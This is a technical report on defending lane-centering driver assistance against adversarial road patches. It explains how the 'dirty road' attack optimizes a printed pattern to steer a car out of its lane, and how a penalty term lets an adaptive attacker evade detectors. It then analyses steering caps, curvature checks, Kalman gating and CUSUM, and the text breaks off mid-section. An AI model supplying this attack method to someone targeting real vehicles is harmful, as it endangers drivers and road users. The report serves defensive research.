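# Defenses for lane perception against adversarial markings on the road surface

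## How lane centering works and how a marking on the road misdirects it

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers continuously to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Tesla, GM, Honda, Toyota and Volvo have all sold cars with it. The driver still has to watch the road and take the wheel as soon as something goes wrong. The system relies mostly on a front camera and a neural network, which turns each image into a description of the lane that is used to steer the car. A person who changes how the road surface looks can therefore try to change where the car goes without touching the car.

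An adversarial marking is a pattern of specks and smears computed by an optimization program to push the network toward a particular wrong output. It can look like ordinary dirt or wear. Defenses act at different points between the camera and the steering wheel, so understanding them requires knowing how the system turns an image into steering.

Much of the public evidence comes from openpilot, an open-source system from the company comma, which owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a device much like a dashcam. Researchers favour it because they can read and run its code, which they cannot do with Tesla's or GM's. Results for openpilot may or may not carry over to those closed systems.

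### One camera frame, from the lens to the steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual lane centering design in enough detail to trace a single frame through it. The paper examines openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

The software first crops the frame to a region around its centre, where the road surface and its lines are. Cropping makes the network faster and more accurate, but it also means that much of the network's input is road surface, the part of the scene that an attacker can cover with a printed sheet.

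Next, the network detects the lane lines, outputting a series of points along the left line and another along the right. In openpilot 0.7.0, the network has a recurrent part that carries information over from earlier frames. Lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so this memory steadies the output, but it also lets a misleading frame affect the output for later frames.

The software then fits a curve to each set of points. Let $P_l$ hold the sideways positions of the left line's points at distances $d = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ ahead of the car. Sato and colleagues write the least-squares fit of a polynomial of degree $n$ as

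$$\xi_l = (V^T V)^{-1} V^T P_l$$

where the row of the matrix $V$ for distance $d$ holds $1, d, d^2, \dots, d^n$, and $\xi_l$ holds the coefficients of the curve. The right line gets the same treatment. The desired driving path is the average of the two curves:

$$\xi_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi_l + \xi_r), \qquad \rho(d) = [1, d, d^2, \dots, d^n]\,\xi_d$$

By this formula, a 20 cm error in one detected line moves the path by 10 cm, and the same error in both lines moves it by 20 cm. An attacker therefore moves the path furthest by bending both detected lines in the same direction.

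A controller takes the path and the car's current state and calculates a steering angle. Some systems use a PID controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Others, including openpilot 0.7.0, use model predictive control (MPC), which simulates the next stretch of driving and picks the steering that best follows the path within the car's physical limits.

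The last stage is the actuator, which turns the wheels. The system limits how fast the steering angle can change. openpilot's control loop runs a hundred times a second, and for the vehicle models in these experiments, each 10-millisecond step can change the angle by at most 0.25°. There are five steps between camera frames. Even if a marking completely fools the network in a single frame and the controller commands a 90° turn, the steering moves only 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 45 mph (72 km/h) the car drifts by at most 0.3 mm in that time.

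That new image shows the road from a slightly different position, so researchers call this a closed loop. In normal driving the loop corrects mistakes. If the car strays left, its lane appears further to the right in the image, and the car steers back. An attack has to overcome this correction in frame after frame. If it does, the small errors add up quickly, because the steering angle grows from frame to frame, even a constant steering angle keeps turning the car, and the car moves further sideways for as long as its heading is wrong.

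### The dirty road patch

In 2019, researchers at Tencent used white stickers to make Tesla Autopilot follow fake lane lines on a stretch of road that had no real ones. Sato and colleagues took on the harder task of misleading a lane-centering system on a properly marked road while leaving the markings visible.

The attack uses an adhesive sheet like the ones road crews lay over cracks. The sheet is asphalt grey, with a pattern printed only in lighter greys so that it looks like dust or stains. Where the sheet covers a lane line, the attacker reprints the line exactly and keeps every part of the pattern darker than the line. A driver sees an intact lane with a dirty patch. The camera also still captures the true lines, so a defense might be able to recover them.

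The attacker needs the same lane-centering system as the victim, full knowledge of its network, and one recording of the target road to compute the pattern. A program pastes a trial patch into the first recorded frame and runs the lane-centering software on the result. It uses the resulting steering angle and a simple motion model to calculate the position the car would have reached by the next frame. It shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to match that position, and repeats the process to the end of the clip. The program then calculates how each part of the patch should change to bend the desired path further, averages these changes over all the frames, adjusts the patch, and starts again.

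The program maximizes the slope of the desired path, summed over points ahead of the car and over frames. The steering angle would be a more natural target, but the controller's calculations do not allow the gradients that this kind of optimization needs. Simulating the drive frame by frame makes the attack much more successful. Sato and colleagues compared their attack with a version that optimized the patch for random views around a single frame. With 36 m of road to work on, the single-frame version succeeded in 50% of cases and the full attack in 100%.

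An attack counts as successful here only if the car reaches a lateral deviation (its sideways distance from where it should be) of at least 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds. Each distance is $(L - C)/2$, the gap between a centred car and the lane line, where $L$ is the width of the lane and $C$ the width of the car with its mirrors. The time limit is the lowest of several official figures for how long a driver takes to notice a hazard and brake. Sato and colleagues argue that taking back the wheel from a car that has been steering itself is a comparable reaction, and probably a slower one.

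"Dirty Road Can Attack" tested the attack on 40 ten-second clips from comma's public recordings of drives between San Jose and San Francisco, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip was attacked twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. In these 80 scenarios, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with the faintest pattern and 100% of the time with two more visible ones. Successful attacks took an average of 0.903 seconds, or about 18 camera frames, with the faintest pattern and slightly less with the others. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long.

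No car drove over a real patch to produce these figures. They come from synthesized images and a motion model, and Sato and colleagues closed parts of the gap separately:

- They printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed the real openpilot camera at them. The software asked for 24.5° of steering to the left, close to the 23.4° that the attack had been computed to produce, and for 0.9° to the right without the patch.
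- In a driving simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.
- In a real Toyota Camry they fed the attack's false lane output straight into the software, and the car struck cardboard boxes beside the lane in ten trials out of ten.

The Camry trials also tested the car's other safety features. The lane departure warning did not sound, because it relies on the same lane detection as the steering and so had the same error. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never engaged. Any check that relies on the attacked network's lane detection is liable to fail in the same way as the lane departure warning.

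### Systems whose network predicts the path

comma has since removed lane lines from openpilot's steering. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, recounts the change as the company's head of autonomy. For most of its early years openpilot steered by the lines and used a predicted human path only where the lines were unclear. In March 2021 comma shipped, as an option, the first model that could steer well without being told to stay between lines, and in July 2022 it made this the default. Such a network learns from recorded human driving and outputs a path directly.

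An MPC stage remained for a while, first in the car and later only in training, where it supplied the correct actions for the network to imitate. Comma's release *openpilot 0.10* (2025) removed it from both. The network now outputs a trajectory that starts from the car's current state. It learns to do this from a "world model", a second, larger network that predicts what the cameras would show next after a given steering action. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes the method. The driving network is trained in a simulator built from real drives, while a supervising model with access to future states provides examples of how to get back to what the human driver did.

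In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), one network still predicts lane lines and road edges, but comma uses them only for the picture on the driver's screen. A second, small network takes two seconds of context at five frames per second and outputs the driving actions. The last stages of the older pipeline survive in some form. Schäfer describes low-level controllers that steer toward the curvature the network outputs, and the 0.11 display shows how close the car is to its steering limits.

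Openpilot 0.11 steers without curve fitting or averaging, and so without the quantities that many published defenses inspect. A test of whether the detected lines bend too sharply, or whether they agree with a map, would be checking lines that openpilot only draws on a screen. Comparing those lines with the predicted path might still help a monitor detect an attack. But an attacker can optimize a patch against the path alone, and one would have to measure whether the lines would then bend with it. Defenses that work on the image or the steering command carry over more directly. It is hard to establish from outside how far other manufacturers' cars still rely on lane lines for steering in 2026, because most manufacturers, unlike comma, do not document their designs in public.

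A network that predicts the path directly can still be misled by a marking, because its input is still the image. During training, comma adds disturbances so that the network learns to recover from them, but the ones it lists are things like lag and steering error. Such random disturbances are a much weaker test than an optimized pattern.

There is little direct evidence on path-predicting systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests one of the simplest, on small research cars. Each car keeps the bottom half of the camera frame, and a network predicts a single target point on the road. A proportional controller converts that point's sideways position into a steering angle, and a rate-limited motor turns the wheels. Fake lane lines from a projector caused large steering deviations. The cars had no defenses and moved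 at only 1 to 2 metres per second, so the result is only weak evidence about highway driving.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches against larger planning networks that generate whole trajectories. The patches caused frontal collisions but never sent the car off the road or into the wrong direction of travel, a different failure from the one Sato and colleagues produced. This result comes from a single recorded drive, and *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on complete driving systems, notes that very little work has examined the robustness of such systems in a closed loop, where each steering error changes the next image.

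### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to succeed despite it. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker can buy or rent the victim's model of car and reverse-engineer its lane-centering software. A defense would normally be part of that software, so it would be strange to assume that the attacker never finds it.

The method of attack needs little change. Say the attacker looks for a patch $P$ that minimizes a loss $\mathcal{L}(P)$, which is low when the car leaves its lane, and say the defense raises an alarm when some score $D(P)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The attacker can minimize

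$$\mathcal{L}(P) + \mu \max(0,\, D(P) - \tau)$$

instead, and raise the weight $\mu$ until the alarm stays quiet. If the defense does not allow gradients, a smooth approximation may do, just as the slope of the path stood in for the steering angle.

Testing a defense only on old attacks can be badly misleading, because nobody optimized those patches against it. In tests by Sato and colleagues that gave each attack only 12 m of road, drawn white lines in the style of the Tencent stickers succeeded in 2.5% of cases and single-frame patches in none, but the dirty road patch succeeded in 66% against the same software. The first two results alone would have made openpilot seem nearly immune to markings of that length. In *Off the Rails*, patches barely affected one planner, but attacks that altered the image digitally degraded it substantially. The paper attributes the first result to the constraints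 on the patch rather than to any general robustness.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li et al., 2025) tested patches in the driving simulator CARLA against three complete driving programs from a public competition. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it bent the path that the network predicted in two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars held their lanes. If the predicted path points too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule in both programs overrides the network and steers the car toward the target. When this rule was switched off, the patch pushed TCP's car out of its lane, but NEAT still turned correctly, probably because of its PID controller.

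The rules look like an effective defense, though they were there to catch ordinary errors. Wong and colleagues calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in their simulated town. But their attacker knew only the network's weights, not the rules or the controller. The car also stayed in its lane when they replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn, but such a rule catches gross errors like this most easily. A patch that bent the path gently enough to stay within the rule's tolerance might have done better. They did not try one, and they recommend that future studies give the attacker knowledge of the rules and the controller. The rule also needs a planned route with GPS targets, which the competition provides but a driver who has only switched on lane centering may not have entered.

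### What to ask of a defense

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attacked test drives in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. That rate depends on where the goal is set. If a defense cuts a highway drift from 0.80 m to 0.70 m, the attack counts as a failure instead of a success, even though the car is still only 3.5 cm from the line. On a local road, both drifts would count as successes. Deviation in metres is a more informative measure of a defense's effect, provided it comes from a closed-loop test, in which the car's steering changes the camera's next images.

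A defense can interfere with normal driving by raising false alarms, so its false alarm rate, the share of normal cases it wrongly flags as attacks, has to be very low. At twenty frames a second a camera delivers 72,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand, and alerts the driver each time, does so 72 times an hour. Makers can avoid this by setting the threshold high, but the detector then misses attacks. Sato and colleagues suspect that this is why the Camry's emergency braking never engaged, since according to Toyota's manual it is reserved for cases where a collision is extremely likely. Some defenses also make normal driving worse without raising an alarm, for instance by making the car wander in its lane or steer too weakly in a sharp bend.

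A useful way to assess a defense is to measure how much harder an attack becomes for someone who knows the defense. If the attacker now needs 36 m of patch instead of 12 m, or four seconds instead of one, the defense has achieved a good deal, since four seconds gives an attentive driver time to take the wheel. The attacker may also aim to set off the defense's alarm, so that the car hands back control or brakes where the attacker wants.

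## Limits on steering and sideways acceleration

The simplest defense against a misleading marking is a cap on how hard the car can steer. If the network outputs a turn sharper than the cap allows, the car makes a gentler one, whether or not the attack is detected. The cap does not depend on the camera image, so an attacker who fully controls the image still cannot raise it.

Engineers limit how fast the steering wheel turns (steering angle rate), the twisting force from the steering motor (steering torque), the car's sideways acceleration (lateral acceleration), and the rate at which acceleration changes (jerk, in m/s³). A car at speed $v$ on a path of curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the radius of the bend) has lateral acceleration $a = v^2\kappa$. A car can limit angle and torque directly, but acceleration and jerk are better indicators of where it will end up, and the rules for whole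 vehicles mostly use those.

### What regulations and standards allow

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, though not the United States, a maker needs approval under United Nations regulations before selling a new model. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets the basic rules for steering. The maker of a lane-keeping function declares the highest lateral acceleration at which it will work, which may not exceed 3 m/s² at any speed for cars, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier trucks. The jerk that the system generates, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. The regulation limits torque only indirectly, by requiring that a driver be able to override the system with at most 50 newtons of force on the steering wheel, which is about 9.5 newton-metres on a wheel of 19 cm radius.

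*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. It gives the same figures for acceleration and jerk. It also requires, more generally, that a driver with a realistic reaction time be able to control whatever the system does, even when it fails. It lists limiting the steering output as one way to achieve this, but gives no number for the limit.

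The voluntary standard ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), also limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² and sideways jerk to 5 m/s³. It requires the acceleration limit but only recommends the jerk limit.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive in place of the driver at up to 130 km/h. Limits that give the driver time to react are of little use in these systems, since the driver may not be watching the road. The regulation requires the system to manage every situation, including its own failures.

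GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, a page that tracks changes to the steering regulation, records a 2020 proposal by AVERE, a European electric-vehicle association, to raise these limits. It would have allowed cars 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing temperatures. According to the page, the UN working party was still divided over the proposal that February. Four years later, Regulation 171 kept the limit at 3 m/s². GlobalAutoRegs also lists a later series of amendments to Regulation 79, so a new car may have to meet somewhat different limits from those of 2018.

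### Which part of the car enforces the limits

Authorities check the whole vehicle against these limits before it goes on sale, but the manufacturer decides which component enforces them. In openpilot, anyone can read the code to see which component does this.

comma's documentation page *Safety* lists two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control at once, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, comma follows the limits in ISO 11270. Several layers share the work.

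The car's own power steering is the layer of defense closest to the wheels. openpilot steers by sending messages the carmaker created for its own driver-assistance features. The steering unit limits the torque it applies in response, and this limit usually depends on speed. In Hondas, the limit is so low that no message can make the wheel jerk.

The next layer is the panda, comma's interface between openpilot's computer and the car's internal network. comma explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that the panda further restricts how openpilot can use the steering messages, and that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. The limits are valuable against a patch because they are enforced between the fooled network and the steering motor. comma bans users from its servers if they run modified versions of openpilot that weaken these checks.

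openpilot's control software also has limits of its own. In one version of the code for Toyotas, the torque command on some models can rise by 15 units every 10 milliseconds, up to a maximum of 1,500, so full torque takes a second to build up. It can fall by 25 units in the same interval, and so dies away in 0.6 seconds. This asymmetry helps a little against an attack, because the car can stop steering the wrong way faster than it started. Once it has to steer back in the other direction, the slower limit applies again.

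A torque limit is the hardest of these to convert into a distance. How far the car moves sideways for a given torque depends on its speed, its tyres and the steering unit, so a manufacturer has to measure the effect on each model. An angle limit is easier to convert, and openpilot's limit can be used to calculate what a patch can achieve.

### One misleading frame, and twenty in a row

With the steering wheel limited to 1.25° per camera frame, Sato and colleagues put the effect of one misleading frame at up to 0.3 mm at 45 mph. The figure is easy to check for a Toyota Camry, which has a wheelbase of 2.82 m and turns its front wheels by 1° for every 13.7° at the steering wheel. Ignoring tyre slip, 1.25° at the steering wheel gives

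$$\kappa = \frac{\tan(1.25^\circ / 13.7)}{2.82\ \text{m}} \approx 0.00056\ \text{m}^{-1}, \qquad a = v^2\kappa \approx 20.1^2 \times 0.00056 \approx 0.23\ \text{m/s}^2$$

and over the 0.05 seconds between frames

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.23 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.0003\ \text{m}.$$

This slightly overstates the effect because it assumes the full 1.25° from the start. If the angle builds up by 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, as the limit requires, the car moves sideways only about 0.1 mm. It also ends up pointing very slightly the wrong way. If the next frame is clean and the steering returns to centre at the same rate, the car then drifts sideways at about 1 cm per second, which lane centering easily corrects.

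So the limit makes a single bad frame harmless, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary glitch. It does much less against a long run of bad frames. If the steering wheel keeps turning at the maximum rate, lateral acceleration keeps growing, at a constant jerk $j$ of about 4.6 m/s³ in the Camry example. The deviation then grows with the cube of the time:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$$

Doubling the number of frames multiplies the deviation by eight. The car has moved 1.2 cm sideways after five frames, 9.5 cm after ten, and 76 cm after twenty (one second), which is enough to cross the lane line on a highway.

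Sato and colleagues optimized their patch over a whole simulated approach to overcome the steering limit. Their high success rate therefore shows what an attacker who knows about this limit can achieve, at least in simulation. Their average of about 18 frames covers both highways and local roads, and it is lower than it would be for highways alone because local roads require a smaller deviation.

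A constant limit on the steering angle rate also protects less as the car goes faster. At a given steering angle, sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed, so without tyre slip the same steering rate produces about twice as much jerk at 65 mph as at 45. For Toyotas that accept an angle command instead of torque, openpilot tightens the limit with speed, from 0.3° per command at 5 m/s to 0.15° at 25 m/s. At 75 mph, this allows 7.5° per second and a jerk of about 2 m/s³ when steering into a turn. Such a limit slows an attack considerably, but at that jerk the car could still cross a lane line on a highway in about 1.3 seconds.

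### How soon the car can leave its lane

comma has worked out what ISO's limits mean in distance. *Safety* gives 0.9 seconds of maximum steering for a lateral deviation of 1 m. The same kind of calculation works for the deviations that put a car on the line in the tests by Sato and colleagues, 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road.

Take a car in the centre of a straight lane, pointing straight ahead. If it accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² from the first instant, $d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ gives

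$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.735}{3}} = 0.70\ \text{s}.$$

A jerk limit lengthens this time by an amount that depends on how the limit is read. If jerk may never exceed 5 m/s³, acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². The car has moved only 0.18 m by then, and it reaches the line, at 0.735 m, after 0.98 seconds. But the regulations and the ISO standard limit the average jerk over half a second to 5 m/s³, which permits a sudden jump of 2.5 m/s². If acceleration jumps by that much at the start and by the remaining 0.5 m/s² half a second later, the car reaches the line after 0.76 seconds. Comma seems to use this looser reading as well, since it gives 0.88 seconds for a deviation of 1 m.

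| Limit on the steering | Highway, 0.735 m | Local road, 0.285 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s², reached at once | 0.70 s | 0.44 s |
| 3 m/s², jerk averaging at most 5 m/s³ over half a second | 0.76 s | 0.48 s |
| 3 m/s², jerk never above 5 m/s³ | 0.98 s | 0.70 s |

No steering motor can produce an instantaneous jump, so a real car's time would probably fall between those in the last two rows. All the times are far below the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a driver to react.

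The driver has less time than the table suggests, because a car that reaches the line is already moving sideways. At a constant sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it crosses the line at 2.1 m/s. To stop it at the line, the driver would have to start steering back equally hard when the car is halfway there, after about half a second. The 50-newton limit ensures that the driver is strong enough to do this, but not that the driver will react in time. The driver's hands may also be off the wheel, because UN Regulation No. 79 allows a lane-keeping system to wait up to 15 seconds before showing a hands-off warning.

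The other defenses must also work within these times. At twenty frames a second, a detector has between 14 and 20 frames to detect a full-strength attack on a highway. An alert to the driver would then come too late, so the car has to respond by itself.

### Why a lower cap does not solve the problem

One could lower the cap until the driver does have time. Keeping the deviation below 0.735 m for 2.5 seconds requires

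$$a \le \frac{2d}{t^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.735}{2.5^2} \approx 0.235\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

But a car needs lateral acceleration to follow a bend. At 29 m/s (65 mph), 0.235 m/s² is only enough for curves with a radius above $v^2/a \approx 3.6$ km. ISO counts a road as straight when the radius exceeds 5 km, so this car could steer itself only along straight roads and very gentle curves. On a local road the cap would have to be about 0.09 m/s², and even at 30 mph the car could then follow only curves with a radius above about 2 km.

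Such a low cap would also violate the 2018 text of UN Regulation No. 79, which sets a minimum as well as a maximum. Between 100 and 130 km/h, a lane-keeping system must work at sideways accelerations up to at least 0.8 m/s². At 65 mph (105 km/h), even the weakest system the regulation permits could therefore reach the lane line in about 1.4 seconds if the acceleration began at once.

A fixed cap on sideways acceleration has to be high enough for the sharpest bend that the system should handle. A cap of 3 m/s² allows bends with a radius as small as 280 m at 65 mph. On any straighter road, the car needs only part of that acceleration, and an attacker can use the rest.

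In a bend, an attacker may not need to make the car steer, because the patch can make the road look straight so that the car steers too little. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma argues that in a system with a supervising driver "doing nothing is always a safe option". That is reasonable if the driver is ready to take over, but doing nothing does not keep the car in its lane. A car that goes straight at 65 mph where the road begins to curve with a radius of 1 km is 0.735 m off course in about 1.3 seconds. No cap on steering, however low, can prevent this, because the car has not steered at all.

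### Limits relative to the road's curvature

A tighter limit would apply to the difference between the curve that the car is about to drive and the curve of the road:

$$v^2\,|\kappa_{\text{car}} - \kappa_{\text{road}}| \le a_{\text{rel}}$$

With $a_{\text{rel}}$ at 0.235 m/s², a car that starts in the middle of its lane and parallel to it would take at least 2.5 seconds to drift 0.735 m, in a bend as well as on a straight. The limit would also prevent the car from steering much too little. It would leave some room for routine corrections, such as moving 30 cm back to the centre of the lane, which would take about 2.3 seconds. The driver would still have to intervene eventually, because a car that drifts at this limit for five seconds moves almost 3 m.

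UN Regulation No. 79 already sets a limit of this type for lane changes that the driver requests. During the lane change, the system may add at most 1 m/s² to the sideways acceleration that the curve of the lane requires. Applied to ordinary lane keeping, the same limit would give the driver about 1.2 seconds on a highway. The paragraph that sets this limit does not specify how the car should determine the curve, but the regulation does require the car to confirm by at least two independent means that it is on a divided road closed to pedestrians and cyclists before it offers lane changes.

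How well a relative limit protects against a patch depends on where $\kappa_{\text{road}}$ comes from. If it comes from the lane lines that the camera detects, the patch shifts the limit along with the path, and the car can follow the false curve without ever exceeding the limit. The car's motion sensors can't supply it either, because they measure the curve the car is driving rather than the one it should be driving. A map can supply the curvature if the car knows its position on the map, but the curvature must also be accurate. At 65 mph, an error of 0.0001 per metre, equivalent to mistaking a straight road for a curve of 10 km radius, uses up 0.084 m/s², more than a third of the allowance. With an error of 0.00028 per metre, the limit could force the car to drift out of a correctly detected lane in 2.5 seconds, even without an attack.

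## Checks on lane shape and its change over time

A limit based on the road's curvature fails if a patch can change the curvature that the camera measures. Real lanes come in a few standard widths, bend gradually, and stay in place while the car drives along them, and a false lane may lack these properties. A car can check for them without new hardware by using the camera's lane estimates and the car's speed and yaw rate (how fast it is turning, which cars already measure for stability control).

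### Lane shape in a single frame

openpilot 0.7.0 outputs each lane line as 192 points, one for every metre ahead of the car, and fits a cubic curve to them. Lundquist and Schön, in *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation*, give the coefficients of such a curve a geometric meaning. At distance $d$ ahead, and for small angles, the line's sideways position is

$$\ell(d) = y + \psi d + \frac{c_0}{2}d^2 + \frac{c_1}{6}d^3$$

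where $y$ is the sideways distance from the car to the line, $\psi$ the line's direction relative to the car in radians, $c_0$ the line's curvature beside the car, and $c_1$ the rate at which the curvature changes with distance. The formula approximates a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes at a constant rate. Engineers build highways from clothoids, as *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017) notes.

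Lane width is the easiest property to check. Sato and colleagues take the standard US lane width to be 3.6 m on highways and 2.7 m on local roads. If a check accepts any width in this range, an attacker can move one line of a highway lane inwards by 0.9 m, which shifts the middle of the lane by 0.45 m. The check can be stricter if the car remembers the width of its current lane. If that width may change by only 20 cm, moving one line shifts the middle by at most 10 cm. The car can also check that the lines are parallel by measuring the gap between them at several distances ahead.

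Both checks work against a single false line, such as a white stripe painted inside the lane. They do little against the dirty road patch, which bends both detected lines in the same direction and can leave the gap between them unchanged.

A more relevant check would reject any lane that curves more sharply than a radius of 280 m, the limit at 65 mph if lateral acceleration is capped at 3 m/s². This would probably have caught the patch in the 1:12 scale test by Sato and colleagues. The patch caused roughly 24° of steering, which in a car with the Camry's steering geometry corresponds to a bend of about 90 m radius and, at 65 mph, a lateral acceleration of about 9 m/s². But their attack did not have to evade a curvature check. An adaptive attacker would aim for a radius just above 280 m, and the car could still reach the lane line in about a second.

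The bound can be tighter if the car knows what kind of road it is on. *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*, by Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson, includes Swedish traffic data in which one bend has a curvature of about 0.0018 per metre, or a radius of 560 m. Even if that were the sharpest bend allowed, a false bend of the same curvature would steer a car on a straight highway onto the lane line in about a second.

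Finally, the car can check its offset from the lane centre. Lane centering normally keeps this offset well below 0.735 m, the distance at which a car reaches the lane line on a highway. The check catches a detected lane that jumps sideways, but it misses one that is correct beside the car and bends 20 m ahead.

### Predicting the next frame

A lane can look plausible in every image and still move from one image to the next in a way no real lane could. To detect this, the car predicts where the lane should appear next and compares the prediction with the camera's new estimate. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions and measurements according to how uncertain each is.

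The simplest lane trackers predict that nothing changes between frames. *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) does this for a car called Zeus, and justifies it by the car's low speed and high frame rate. At highway speed it is better to include the car's motion, as Schön and colleagues do.

Let the filter's state be $x = (y, \psi, c_0, c_1)$, now describing the centre of the lane instead of one line, with left as positive. The car drives at speed $v$ with yaw rate $\omega$, and a new frame arrives after $T$ seconds. The predicted state is

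$$
\begin{aligned}
y' &= y + vT\psi\\
\psi' &= \psi + vTc_0 - T\omega\\
c_0' &= c_0 + vTc_1\\
c_1' &= c_1
\end{aligned}
$$

If the lane points left of the car's heading, its centre moves left relative to the car as the car drives forward. If the road bends left, the lane's direction turns left relative to the car, unless the car turns with it. Schön and colleagues also track the lane's width, which they assume is constant.

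In matrix form, with $F$ and $G$ holding the coefficients above, the prediction and its uncertainty are

$$\hat{x}_{k|k-1} = F\hat{x}_{k-1} + G\omega, \qquad P_{k|k-1} = FP_{k-1}F^T + Q$$

where $P$ is the covariance of the error in the state and $Q$ allows for everything the equations leave out. The camera then supplies a measurement $z_k$ of offset, direction and curvature. The residual is the difference between this measurement and the prediction:

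$$r_k = z_k - H\hat{x}_{k|k-1}, \qquad \Sigma_k = HP_{k|k-1}H^T + R$$

Here $H$ picks out the three measured quantities, $R$ is the covariance of the camera's error, and $\Sigma_k$ is the predicted covariance of the residual.

An ordinary Kalman filter would now move its estimate toward the measurement, however strange the measurement is. *Preprocessing Methods of Lane Detection and Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2021) names this inability to reject outliers as a cause of tracking failure. A defense therefore needs a gate, which first calculates

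$$D_k = r_k^T\Sigma_k^{-1}r_k$$

and rejects the measurement if $D_k$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. If $D_k$ is small enough, the filter updates as usual:

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_{k|k-1} + K_k r_k, \qquad K_k = P_{k|k-1}H^T\Sigma_k^{-1}, \qquad P_k = (I - K_kH)P_{k|k-1}$$

If the errors are Gaussian, $D_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution in normal driving, with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured quantities, so one can choose $\alpha$ to give an acceptable false alarm rate. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains that the average number of frames between false alarms is one divided by that rate. One false alarm an hour, or one in 72,000 frames, requires $\alpha \approx 18.9$ for a single quantity and $\alpha \approx 25.2$ for three. Real cameras will probably produce more false alarms, because a shadow or a worn line causes large errors that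 last for many frames.

### A sudden shift of half a metre

Suppose a car is driving at 29 m/s (65 mph) on a straight road. The lane centre is 0.10 m to its left, and the lane points 0.01 radians to the left of the car's heading. After 0.05 seconds the filter predicts an offset of

$$0.10 + 29 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.11\ \text{m}.$$

The camera then puts the lane centre at 0.61 m, so the residual is 0.5 m. Say the camera's offset has a standard error of 5 cm and the prediction one of 3 cm. Checking the offset alone gives

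$$D = \frac{0.5^2}{0.05^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 74,$$

far above 18.9, and the gate rejects the measurement. For the lane to have really shifted this far, the car would have had to slide sideways at 10 m/s.

With these errors, the gate accepts shifts of up to 25 cm per frame. If the standard errors were 10 cm for the camera and 5 cm for the prediction, it would accept up to 49 cm and would only just have rejected this shift.

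After rejecting a frame, the car can steer by the predicted lane, but the prediction's error grows with the distance driven. If the filter's last estimate was wrong by 0.005 radians in direction and 0.0002 per metre in curvature, the predicted lane is off by 9 cm after half a second at 65 mph. It is off by 40 cm after 43 m, the distance from 7 m before a 36 m patch to the patch's far end. That error is tolerable on a highway, but on a local road it exceeds the 28.5 cm that puts the car on the lane line.

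The filter also needs a rule for when to drop its old estimate, since a lane that stays in its new place for long enough may be real. *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)* (2018) uses a similar rule for missing lanes, switching its Kalman filter off after ten frames in a row without a lane measurement and on again after ten with one.

### A false bend is harder to catch than a false shift

The dirty road patch makes the lane ahead of the car appear to bend, so the gate has to detect the patch mainly from the curvature, which cameras measure poorly. Schön and colleagues call the vision system's estimates of road geometry "rather crude".

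If the curvature residual has a standard deviation of 0.0005 per metre in normal driving, a gate set for one false alarm an hour accepts a sudden change of up to about 0.0022 per metre. At 65 mph, a car following that change accelerates sideways at 1.8 m/s² and reaches a highway lane line in about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time the steering needs to build up. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, it would take 2.0 seconds. Both standard deviations are illustrative, but they show that the gate's protection depends largely on the accuracy of the curvature estimate.

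Once the filter has accepted a false bend, the car's motion seems consistent with it. The car turns to follow the bend, so its yaw rate is $\omega = vc_0$, and the prediction for $\psi$ no longer changes. If the network keeps outputting the same false bend, with the car centered in it, the residuals return to zero while the car drives out of its real lane. The filter receives further evidence of an attack only if the network still places some part of the lane correctly, such as the lines right beside the car.

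### Adding up residuals with CUSUM

A gate judges each frame separately, so a residual just below its threshold never raises an alarm, however often it occurs. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

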